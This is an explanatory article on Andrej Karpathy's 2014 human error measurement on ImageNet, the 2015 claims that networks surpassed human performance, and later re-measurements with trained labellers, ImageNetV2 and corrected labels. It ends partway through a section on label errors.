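# Karpathy's 2014 human baseline on ImageNet and the claims of superhuman vision

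## How Karpathy measured human error on ImageNet in 2014

ImageNet is a large database of photographs sorted by the objects they show. Since 2010 researchers have used part of it to measure how well computer programs recognise objects. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, tested how well a person does on the same task. He labelled 1,500 of the test photographs and got 5.1% of them wrong, under a rule that allows five guesses per photograph. The best program of that year got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. Within six months, groups at Microsoft and Google had reported error rates below 5.1%, and people began to call Karpathy's score the human level that machines had passed. Karpathy writes on his home page that he is jokingly called the "reference human for ImageNet".

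### The contest and its scoring

The test is part of a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which lists Karpathy among its twelve authors, describes the contest's history. By August 2014, ImageNet held about 14.2 million images under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The contest uses 1,000 of those headings as classes. The organisers chose them so that no class contains another, so the list has "Border terrier" but not "dog". For the 2012 contest, they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine-grained recognition, the ability to tell similar classes apart. That brought the number of breeds to about 120, and the list stayed the same through 2014.

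Teams receive about 1.28 million labelled images for training their programs and 50,000 labelled validation images for checking progress. The organisers then score each program on a test set of another 100,000 images, whose labels they withhold. Every image has exactly one official label.

One label per image makes for awkward scoring. A photograph with the label "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a program has no way to know which fruit the organisers had in mind. The contest rules therefore allow five guesses, and an image counts as correct if any of the five matches. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none does. If dᵢⱼ is 0 when guess j on image i matches the official label and 1 when it does not, then over N images

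error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Top-1 accuracy is stricter: it is the share of images for which the single best guess matches the official label. The organisers at first computed top-1 error as well, and also a graded score that punished confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds. All the measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 they used only top-5 error. (Later researchers added multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label that reviewers judged correct.)

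The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. The drop in 2012 came from a convolutional neural network, a program that learns layers of image filters from the training data instead of using features that engineers design. By 2014 almost every team used one. The classes changed somewhat before 2012, so the earlier figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones, but the test set stayed the same from 2012 to 2014.

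The 2014 winner was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from Google. Szegedy (2014), in *Building a deeper understanding of images*, says it had more than 20 layers of learned parameters but less than a tenth as many parameters as most leading vision networks of the time. His team also submitted ensembles, which averaged the outputs of up to seven such models. In the official ImageNet results, GoogLeNet had an error of 6.66%, compared with 7.33% for the runner-up from Oxford.

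### Why human error is not zero

Human error on ImageNet is above zero even though people supplied the official labels, because those people answered a much easier question than Karpathy did.

To fill the class "Border terrier", the organisers sent the name and its synonyms, in several languages, to image search engines. They then showed the results and a definition of the class to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who decided whether each image contained a Border terrier. Several workers voted on each image, and it entered the dataset if a convincing majority said yes. The workers never had to choose between "Border terrier" and "Australian terrier", whereas an entrant in the contest has to choose among those two classes and 998 others.

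*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, a 2020 study of the labels, makes the same distinction between validating one proposed label and classifying an image. It describes asking untrained annotators to pick from all 1,000 classes as infeasible. When the ImageNet team first planned how to check search results, it estimated that a person could get through two images a second, while Karpathy needed about a minute to classify each one.

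The official labels are also imperfect. Russakovsky and colleagues found about 5 wrong labels in the 1,500 images of the human study, or 0.3%. That count leaves out photographs whose official label is, as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) puts it, only one of many equally valid descriptions. In such cases, a correct answer can count as an error. The annotators in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) were still going through ImageNet images and giving some objects several labels.

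### The experiment

Karpathy had earlier tested himself on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten classes. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he reported 94% accuracy on 400 images, when the best program reached about 80%. With ten classes he could press a number key for each answer, but ImageNet's thousand classes required a proper labeling tool.

Karpathy built a web page with the test image on one side and the full list of 1,000 classes on the other. Each class name had 13 example images from the training set next to it, so the labeller could scan the classes quickly by eye. The list followed the ImageNet hierarchy, which grouped related classes such as motor vehicles. The labeller could scroll through the list or search it by text, and clicked on five classes for each image.

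The hard part was finding people who could use the page well. Karpathy (2014) describes his failed attempts in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, a post of 2 September. He first considered putting the task on Mechanical Turk, and then hiring undergraduates. Next he held a labelling party for members of his lab, some of whom had worked with these classes for a while. He also tried using GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list of 1,000 classes to about 100, but people still overlooked the right class, with error rates of up to 13–15%. He finally decided that going through the training himself was the most efficient way to get near GoogLeNet's accuracy.

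Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images drawn at random. He averaged one image a minute, so the test images alone took about 25 hours, and he said he enjoyed only about the first 200. He recognised many images quickly, but a breed of dog, a bird or a monkey could take several minutes of close comparison.

Karpathy is annotator A1 in the paper. Annotator A2, a second member of the lab, practised on 100 images and then labelled 258 (280 according to Karpathy's post). A2's top-5 error was 12.0%.

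Karpathy also put a version of the page online, with validation images, and invited visitors to beat GoogLeNet. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people without training tried it and had error rates from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. These numbers are rough, because the five were not a random sample and each spent as long on an image as they had patience for. Still, the rates are about what one would expect after the failed attempts at Stanford.

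### What the counts support

The human labellers and GoogLeNet answered the same images, so each image falls into one of four groups. Russakovsky and colleagues published the counts:

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the human right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Total images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
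| GoogLeNet top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

A1 made 46 + 30 = 76 errors and GoogLeNet made 72 + 30 = 102. The human made 26 fewer errors, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

Russakovsky and colleagues used a z-test for two proportions to check whether the human's lead could be due to chance. The test assumes that the human and the program have the same true error rate. Pooling their results gives 178 errors in 3,000 answers, or 5.93%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0593 × 0.9407 × 2/1500), about 0.0086. The observed difference of 0.0173 is 2.01 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.022. If the two were equally good, a human lead at least this large would occur in about one in 45 such experiments.

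This test discards information by treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,500 images. Images that are hard for a person tend to be hard for the program too. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to fail on about 5 images (76 × 102 / 1,500), but both failed on 30. Evaluation researchers now advise comparing scores question by question in such cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired comparison in general. Both papers are about language models, but the same reasoning applies to photographs.

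McNemar's test is the usual paired method for right-or-wrong answers, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) sets it out for two classifiers. The test leaves out the 1,382 images on which Karpathy (A1) and GoogLeNet were both right or both wrong, since those cannot show which was better. On the remaining 118 images, only one of them was right. If the two were equally good, Karpathy would be expected to be right on about 59 of these, but he was right on 72. The test statistic is (72 − 46)/√(72 + 46) = 2.39, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.008, or 0.011 with the standard correction for small counts. The evidence that Karpathy beat GoogLeNet is therefore somewhat stronger than the ImageNet paper's own figure suggests. The size of his lead is much less certain, with a 95% interval from the same paired counts running from about 0.3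 percentage points to a little over 3.

Karpathy's own error rate also has a margin of error. He made 76 errors in 1,500 images, so the standard error is √(0.0507 × 0.9493/1500), or 0.57 percentage points, and a 95% interval is roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. This interval estimates the error rate that Karpathy, with his training and patience, would have had on the whole test set. It accounts for chance in which 1,500 images he drew, but not for differences between him and other people.

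A2 is nearly the only evidence the study offers on that question, and A2 did worse than GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet was right on 24 of the 32 images that only one of them classified correctly, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002 by McNemar's test. Whether "humans" were better than the best program in 2014 thus depended on which of the two annotators was compared with it. The paper concludes, with some care, that "a trained human annotator is capable of outperforming the best model". One person's result is enough to establish that, but not to establish a human level. In a note he added in February 2015, Karpathy called his score one point on a curve.

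The paper also gives a lower estimate of human error, 2.4%, based on the 204 images that A1 and A2 both labelled. Both were right on 174, only A1 on 19, only A2 on 6, and neither on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues imagined an "optimistic" human who is right whenever at least one of the two is right, and compared this human's 2.4% error with GoogLeNet's 4.9% on the same images. The comparison favours the human side, because two people with five guesses each have up to ten guesses between them, and a real team would have to cut those down to five without knowing the answer. It also rests on 5 errors against 10, and the researchers attributed 2 of the 5 to faults in the official labels. Still, it is plausible that a good part of A1's error was not inherent in the images, since a colleague with much less practice correctly labelled 6 of the 11 images A1 missed.

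### Where the errors fell

The researchers then sorted A1's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by cause, by hand. The table lists the causes for which they published counts; a dash marks a count they did not publish.

| Cause | A1 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained recognition | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Class unawareness | 18 (24%) | – |
| Too few example images | 4 (5%) | – |
| Several objects in the image | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
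| Wrong official label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
| Image filter | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Abstract depiction | 0 | 6 (6%) |

GoogLeNet's typical errors look like failures to detect objects. It missed an ant on the stem of a flower and sunglasses on a person standing in plain view. A human labeller could infer from a few feathers near a hand that the hand was holding a quill. The program also had trouble with photographs with altered colours or contrast, a 3D-rendered robotic scorpion, and the shadow of a child on a swing. Most of its remaining errors involved extreme close-ups, rotated views, hidden objects, collages, and containers that one can identify only by reading the text on them.

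Karpathy made different kinds of errors. More than a third were confusions between similar classes, mostly animals, and often the animal was in clear view. Another 18 were cases of what the paper calls class unawareness, in which he missed the right answer because he did not know it was among the 1,000 options. The right class was usually clear once someone pointed it out. Four more errors occurred because the 13 example images for a class did not show enough of its variety. If every example of a Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, has a black coat, a labeller may rule out the breed for a brown dog.

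About two thirds of the errors, 50 of 76, came from not knowing the list of categories or not knowing the animals well enough. Without these, 26 errors remain, or 1.7% of the images. That figure is a lower bound on the error rate of someone who knew both, since even a dog expert will confuse some breeds in a photograph. The sorting also relied on the judgement of researchers who already knew the answers. Still, the breakdown shows that much of the 5.1% error rate came from gaps in knowledge rather than eyesight.

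Nearly half of A2's errors (48.8%) came from failing to spot the right class in the list. These errors affected about 5.9% of all the images A2 labelled, compared with 1.2% for A1, who had practised five times as much. That difference accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two labellers' error rates. Two people are too few to separate the effect of practice from that of talent or patience, but Russakovsky and colleagues also observed that such errors became rarer as a labeller got to know the classes.

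GoogLeNet could not overlook a class, because it gave all 1,000 a score for every image. It had also been trained on 732 to 1,300 images of each class, while Karpathy had 13 examples of each on the screen and his prior knowledge. The 2012 decision to include so many dog breeds made this difference matter more. With about 120 breeds among 1,000 equally common classes, about 180 of his 1,500 photographs would have been of dogs. Even with the same eyesight, he would probably have had a lower error rate on a list with fewer breeds and more household objects.

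## The 2015 papers that reported passing the human figure

Karpathy's 5.1% remained the lowest error rate measured, for a person or a program, for about five months. Between the yearly contests, teams could still submit their guesses for the test images to the organisers' server for scoring. In January 2015 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported 5.98%. Microsoft researchers in Beijing reported 4.94% on 6 February, and Google researchers reported 4.82% a few days later. Baidu reported 4.58% in May, though the organisers objected to how it had used the server. Microsoft reached 3.57% in December.

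| System | Reported | Top-5 test error | Errors per 1,500 images | Best single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy (A1) | September 2014 | 5.1% | 76 | – |
| Baidu, Deep Image | January 2015 | 5.98% | 90 | 7.42% |
| Microsoft, PReLU-net | February 2015 | 4.94% | 74 | 5.71% |
| Google, BN-Inception | February 2015 | 4.82% | 72 | 5.82% |
| Baidu, Deep Image (revised) | May 2015 | 4.58% | 69 | 5.40% |
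| Microsoft, ResNet | December 2015 | 3.57% | 54 | 4.49% |

The programs' test scores all come from ensembles. The last column gives the error of each team's best single network, measured mostly on the validation images.

### What each system changed

Russakovsky and colleagues had found two weaknesses in GoogLeNet, filtered photographs and small objects, which accounted for 35 of its 102 errors on Karpathy's images. Baidu worked on both. In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) describe training larger networks on a custom supercomputer with 144 graphics processors, using many altered copies of each photograph. They tinted the copies, darkened the edges or distorted the picture as a lens might, and they point out that most Instagram filters combine tinting and darkening. They also trained some networks on images of 512 × 512 pixels instead of the usual 256 × 256 or so, which preserved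 the detail of small objects such as a dragonfly.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2015), changed the network's units and its random starting weights. The usual unit, a rectifier, outputs its input y if y is positive and zero otherwise. In their version, the output for a negative input is a·y, and the network learns a during training. They also worked out how large the starting weights should be. Each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about ½·n·Var(w), where n is the number of inputs to a unit and w is a starting weight. Over 20 or 30 layers, the signal dies out or explodes unless that factor is close to 1, so they drew the weights with variance 2/n.

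The learned value of *a* explains only a small part of the gain. With ordinary rectifiers, one of the team's networks had an error of 6.51% on the validation images, compared with 7.1% for the best earlier network. He and colleagues attributed that improvement mainly to training the whole deep network from scratch. Learning *a* reduced the error to 6.28%, and a wider, slightly deeper network reduced it to 5.71%. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.94% on the test set.

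Google's researchers tackled a different obstacle. As the early layers of a network change during training, the inputs to the later layers shift, and those layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescale each input x by its mean μ and standard deviation σ over a small batch of training images:

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, y = γx̂ + β

The network learns γ and β, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. With this change, it matched the original model's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

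By December the Microsoft team could train much deeper networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed that adding layers could make a network worse even on its own training images, as when a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one. They added each block's input x to its output, so that the block computes F(x) + x and only has to learn the correction F. With these shortcuts, 34 layers did better than 18, and 152 did better still. Six such networks together won the 2015 contest.

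### A margin of two images

The February results were a fairer comparison of program and person than many. Karpathy and the programs chose from the same 1,000 classes with five guesses per image, and his images were a random sample of the test set on which the server scored the programs. Microsoft's team trained only on the contest's own data and had no access to the test labels. Karpathy had practised, and did far better than the other people at Stanford who tried the task. ImageNet was also harder than earlier tasks on which programs had matched people, such as reading handwritten digits or recognising traffic signs, because its photographs came from all over the web and varied widely in lighting and viewpoint.

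The margin, however, was small. Microsoft's error of 4.94% equals 74 errors in 1,500 images, and Karpathy made 76. His score has a standard error of 0.57 percentage points, more than four times Microsoft's lead of 0.13 points. Google led by about four images and Baidu, in May, by about seven, which is still less than one standard error. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from Karpathy's score, because the programs' scores are based on 100,000 images and have standard errors of about 0.07 points.

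Karpathy's sample may also have been slightly harder than average. GoogLeNet made 102 errors on it, while its error rate on the full test set would give 100. That difference could easily be chance, but it is as large as Microsoft's margin over the human figure.

None of the 2015 papers compared a network with a person on the same images. The organisers could easily have done so image by image, since each team had to submit guesses for the whole test set, including the 1,500 images Karpathy labelled. Without that comparison, the February results support the claim that the networks matched Karpathy, but not that they beat him.

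ResNet's lead in December was probably too large to be explained by luck in the draw of images. It came to about 22 images, or 2.6 standard errors, and ResNet's 3.57% error rate lies below the whole 95% interval for Karpathy's (4.0% to 6.2%). It was still a lead over only one person. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues later found that only models from 2020 were on par with the best of their five trained labellers.

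The programs also benefited from ensembles, while Karpathy worked alone. No single network in the February papers had an error below 5.7%. Among the systems in the table, ResNet was the first with a single network below 5.1%, and that was on the validation images. A team of people would be a closer human counterpart to six networks pooling their answers than one person is. Still, the contest allowed ensembles, and the number of networks doesn't matter to someone who only wants photographs sorted.

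### Baidu's extra submissions

The server's scores are trustworthy only if teams cannot use them to tune their programs to the test set, so the organisers allowed two submissions a week. On 2 June 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that a Baidu team had submitted at least 200 times between 28 November and 13 May, through at least 30 accounts. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked it to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who denied breaking any rules.

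The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar versions and use the test scores to decide what to try next. If 200 equally good systems had independent errors, the luckiest would score about 2.7 standard errors better than its true error rate, or about 0.18 percentage points. The gain would be smaller for similar systems, whose errors are not independent. Baidu led Google by 0.24 points and Karpathy by about 0.49, so picking the luckiest version probably doesn't fully explain either lead, though it could explain much of the lead over Google. The effect of using test scores to guide development is harder to estimate.

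### How the papers and the press described the result

The 5.1% was one person's score, but the 2015 papers described it in broader terms. The title of Microsoft's paper includes "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". Ioffe and Szegedy wrote of "exceeding the accuracy of human raters", in the plural, and Wu and colleagues at Baidu of "exceeding the human recognition performance". The Baidu paper opens with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997 and says that history is repeating itself. But Kasparov was the world champion of a game with many serious players, while Karpathy was the better of the two labellers in the ImageNet paper. As AI Impacts notes, ImageNet classification is not a popular human activity, so nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do.

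Microsoft's title, read literally, makes no claim beyond ImageNet. He and colleagues describe how Karpathy prepared, and they write that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general. They add that programs still make obvious mistakes on everyday categories, in cases that are trivial for people. Their own results varied widely by class. The ensemble made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes, and it could recognise a coucal (a bird) and a komondor (a dog), but it got 49% of the letter openers wrong, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. He and colleagues cite the spotlights as a case that requires an understanding of context.

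In Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel used stronger language, writing that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify ImageNet's objects, but also quoted the paper's warning at length. Jian Sun, one of the researchers, explained that people can easily tell a sheep from a cow, while computers still make mistakes at this but are better at telling breeds of sheep apart. He added that a computer can pick up distinctions that people cannot observe. The 2014 experiment does not support this claim, because Karpathy's trouble with breeds was largely a lack of knowledge, and he said that he became very good at identifying dogs as he went along.

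The press exaggerated the result. Karlsson writes in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* that mainstream and technology media widely reported the 4.94% as the point at which computers surpassed humans in image recognition.

### Karpathy's reply

Karpathy responded on 14 February 2015, eight days after Microsoft's paper, in an update to his original post. He was astonished at the speed of progress but objected to treating human accuracy as a single number. He argued that it is a curve, because people make fewer errors with more effort and expertise. His own 5.1% error rate was one point on the curve, and the rate of his less practised and less patient labmates was another. After reviewing the types of error he had made, he suggested that an ensemble of very dedicated experts might reach an error rate of 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic lower bound.

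Nobody had measured such a team, but the published counts make the 3% plausible. That rate means 45 errors in 1,500 images, 31 fewer than Karpathy made. To reach it, the experts would have to avoid about three in five of the 50 errors that came from gaps in his knowledge. Reaching the 2% bound would be much harder, because they would have to avoid 46 of the 50.

If human accuracy is a curve, programs passed different points on it in different years. In February 2016, Google's *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* reported a test error of 3.08% for an ensemble of four networks, very close to the 3% mark. The winner of the 2017 contest had an error of 2.25%, according to Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

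| Human performance | Top-5 error | A program with a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained testers (median of five) | 19% | 2012 contest winner, 16.4% |
| A2, after 100 practice images | 12.0% | 2013 contest winner, 11.7% |
| A1, after 500 practice images | 5.1% | Microsoft, February 2015, 4.94% |
| Expert team (Karpathy's estimate) | about 3% | 2017 contest winner, 2.25% |

### How the single figure spread

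Later writers mostly used the single number. In 2020 AI Impacts used it to estimate how long programs took to cross the range of human performance. It took the median score of its five untrained testers as the beginner level and Karpathy's score as the trained level. It estimated that programs passed the beginner level in 2012 and the trained level in 2015, a crossing of three years. Both ends of that range are uncertain because they are based on only five people and one person, respectively. With Karpathy's 3% as the upper end, the crossing would have taken four or five years.

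AI Impacts also used an unusual figure to date the second crossing. It cited ResNet's 4.49%, a single network's error on the validation images, and called it slightly better than the human benchmark. The February papers had already reported test errors below 5.1%, and ResNet's own test error was 3.57%, a much clearer lead. All of these figures put the crossing in 2015.

Some later accounts round Karpathy's 5.1% to 5%. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, describes ResNet's 3.57% as better than "human error for this task at 5%". In his textbook, produced with the AI model Claude Sonnet 5, Birchfield gives about 5% for "a trained human" and says that ResNet was the first to beat it. But systems from Microsoft and Google had scored below 5% ten months earlier, in February 2015. The textbook may omit them because its table lists only contest winners and the February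 results came between contests. ResNet was still the first of these systems whose lead over Karpathy was too large to attribute to chance.

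## Later measurements with more people and corrected labels

The 2014 and 2015 comparisons all used top-5 error and official labels that allow one right answer per image. Later researchers questioned both choices, tested more people, prepared them better, and reviewed the labels by hand.

### The trouble with top-1 and top-5

Shankar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph officially labeled "picket fence". The fence is in the background, while a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown, all classes in the contest, fill the foreground. A program that answers "gown" is wrong under top-1 accuracy.

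Allowing five guesses reduces this problem, but it lets a program get credit without distinguishing similar classes. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, which are hard to tell apart. A program that recognizes a turtle will be marked correct if it lists all five.

A program can also raise its top-1 accuracy by guessing which of several correct labels the organisers chose. *Are we done with ImageNet?* measured this effect. A photograph of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor and a keyboard too, so a program that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Two strong networks matched it 71% of the time. Networks can learn such labelling habits from the training images, which gives them an advantage over a person who simply names what is in the picture.

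Multi-label accuracy avoids these problems. Each image i has a set Lᵢ of labels that reviewers judged correct, and the labeller gives a single answer pᵢ:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ [pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. For the photograph of the fence, "picket fence", "groom", "suit", "bow tie" and "gown" all count as correct. The sets can also include overlapping classes. The organisers intended that no class would contain another, but every African elephant with tusks also belongs to the separate class "tusker".

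To build the sets, three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 networks had given on 40,683 images. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet validation images. The typical network's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. The choice of metric hardly changed the networks' ranking, but it matters more for comparing networks with people.

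### Five trained labellers

Shankar and colleagues then tested five people, labelled A to E, who had all co-written the paper. Their preparation addressed the main causes of Karpathy's errors. They practised on 3,000 validation images and did exercises with immediate feedback on terriers, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups. They could search the class list or explore it as a diagram, and they had 100 example images per class, compared with Karpathy's 13. They also wrote a 400-page labelling guide with entries for 431 classes and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience.

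Each person labelled the same 2,000 images, giving one answer per image. Half came from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a new test set described below. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but a few images took up to 40 minutes, so the whole job took a median of 36 hours, or an average of about 65 seconds per image.

| Multi-label accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
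|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

Three of the five people scored higher on the original images than FixRes, the best network in the study, which had trained on a billion Instagram images before ImageNet. By this measure, all five were 3 to 9 points above the networks of early 2015, when Microsoft reported its 4.94% and networks had supposedly passed human level. This does not show how Karpathy would have compared, because he had less preparation and was scored under a different rule.

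The human lead over the best network of 2020 is much less certain. Labeller E got about 18 more images right than FixRes out of 1,000. Their 95% intervals overlap (96.0–98.2% and 94.0–96.7%), though a paired McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.037. But the researchers knew E was the best of the five people only after seeing the scores. The usual rough correction for this is to multiply the p-value by five, which gives about 0.19. The safest reading is that the best person and the best network were about level on the original images.

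The people and the networks scored about the same but made different mistakes. Dogs made up about 12% of the images but, going by the published percentages, about half of the human errors. Animals of all kinds accounted for about four fifths. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks missed the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, such as a cup, a nail and a spotlight. The two sets had only two images in common, both of dogs.

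On the 590 object classes, the people scored between 97.0% and 99.1% on the original images, compared with 95.0% for FixRes. Labeller C scored above 99% on both sets and made only about one error on the ImageNetV2 objects. This fits Karpathy's errors in 2014, most of which came from not knowing the animals or the class list.

One weakness of the study is that labellers A, B and C had seen all the test images a year earlier, when they reviewed the networks' answers. They stayed away from the data for six months before training, and D and E had never seen the images. Memory probably didn't matter much, since E had the highest score on the original set and A had the lowest on both sets.

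A more serious concern is that the five people also helped decide which answers counted as correct. After the test, they reviewed the unchecked answers, including their own. They could not look up which answers they had given, and they mixed in random answers from the networks. Even so, people who wrote a guide to the classes will tend to agree with labels based on it. The five were also unusually committed, so their scores show what trained people can do rather than how people in general perform.

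### The same test on new photographs

To create ImageNetV2, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to repeat the process used to build ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals, showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48 with instructions close to the original ones, and kept ten images per class. The resulting 10,000 new photographs should be about as hard to classify as the old ones.

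Every network did worse on the new test images than on the old ones, by 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Each extra point a network scored on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their networks to the old images for so long that the scores no longer meant much, because newer networks would then have gained less on the new images than on the old.

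The networks' scores depended heavily on which photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who said that it showed the class. When they instead kept the ten images per class with the highest frequency, the networks scored about 2 points higher than on the original set. Scores on the two versions of the new test set differed by 14 points, although every photograph in both was correctly labelled. Recht and colleagues point out that this sensitivity is a reason for caution about claims of human-level performance.

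Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new images were harder than Recht and colleagues had intended. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by selection frequency, but they estimated it from only about ten workers per image. Flickr search results contain many poor examples of a class, so a high score was more likely to be luck for a new image than for an ImageNet image, which had already passed a selection. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each, where a few will land heads every time by chance.

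With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an average 11.7-point drop unexplained. The correction also lowered the slope from 1.1 to about 1.0, which still shows no sign of tuning to the old test images.

The trained people's multi-label accuracy changed by less than one point on the harder images in ImageNetV2, with four of the five scoring slightly lower and one slightly higher. The three networks in the table lost 5.3 to 8.4 points. With 1,000 images in each set, one person's change has a standard error of about one point, so the harder images may have lowered human accuracy slightly. A drop as large as the networks' would probably have shown up in at least one of the five people.

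Engstrom's correction therefore explains why the new images were harder, but not why they were harder mainly for networks. Photographs that quick crowd workers disagreed about seem to have lowered the networks' accuracy by several points, but barely lowered the accuracy of people who had time and example images. On objects in ImageNetV2, labeller C scored almost 11 points higher than FixRes.

### A closer look at the remaining mistakes

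By 2022 the best networks had reached a top-1 accuracy of about 90%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one of them, Google's ViT-3B (89.5%), made on 20,000 images with multi-label annotations. A panel of five researchers debated the doubtful cases. The title refers to a photograph labelled "dough" that the network classified as a bagel. In another case, the network classified a yellow car without obvious taxi markings as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up the city's taxis and decided that the classification was correct.

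The panel removed 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%) because the answer was correct or unclear, or the reference label was wrong. This raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. A second network, Greedy Soups, reached 98.6% after a similar review. The panel then rescored labeller E's answers with the updated labels and compared E with both networks on the 1,000 original images that E had labelled.

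| Multi-label accuracy (%) | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Labeller E | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |

The review hardly changed E's score of 97.3%, because Shankar and colleagues had already checked every answer their human labellers gave. Nobody had checked the new answers from the 2022 networks, so without the review ViT-3B would have appeared to score below the best person.

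The margins are again small. Greedy Soups got about 12 more images right than E, a difference of 1.9 standard errors if one treats the scores as independent. ViT-3B got four more right than E. On the 590 images of objects, E beat Greedy Soups by one. The networks had clearly caught up with the best of the five labellers on the original photographs, and Greedy Soups had probably moved ahead, mostly because it did better on animals.

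The panel classed about 41% of ViT-3B's remaining mistakes and 36% of Greedy Soups' as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. One network labeled a picture of dough "jigsaw puzzle". ViT-3B mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

The panel collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks had made major mistakes, and proposed them as a separate test. A newer network, CoCa, got 42 of the 68 right. Major mistakes affected less than 1% of all images, so they have little effect on the average score. But they show that a network can make fewer mistakes than a person and still make some that a person would not.

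### How many official labels are wrong

Vasudevan and colleagues looked only at images that a network seemed to get wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents ReImageNet, a new set of labels made by reviewing all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators marked every object that stood out on first viewing, with suggestions from AI models for objects they might have missed. They consulted wildlife reference sites and rewrote class definitions that did not fit the photographs.

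About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Several labels were valid for 33.3% of the images, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The table below breaks down the published counts, which imply that the 12% includes the 3.8%. The last two columns give the accuracy of EVA-02, a specialised ImageNet classifier, and GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model that handles text and images.

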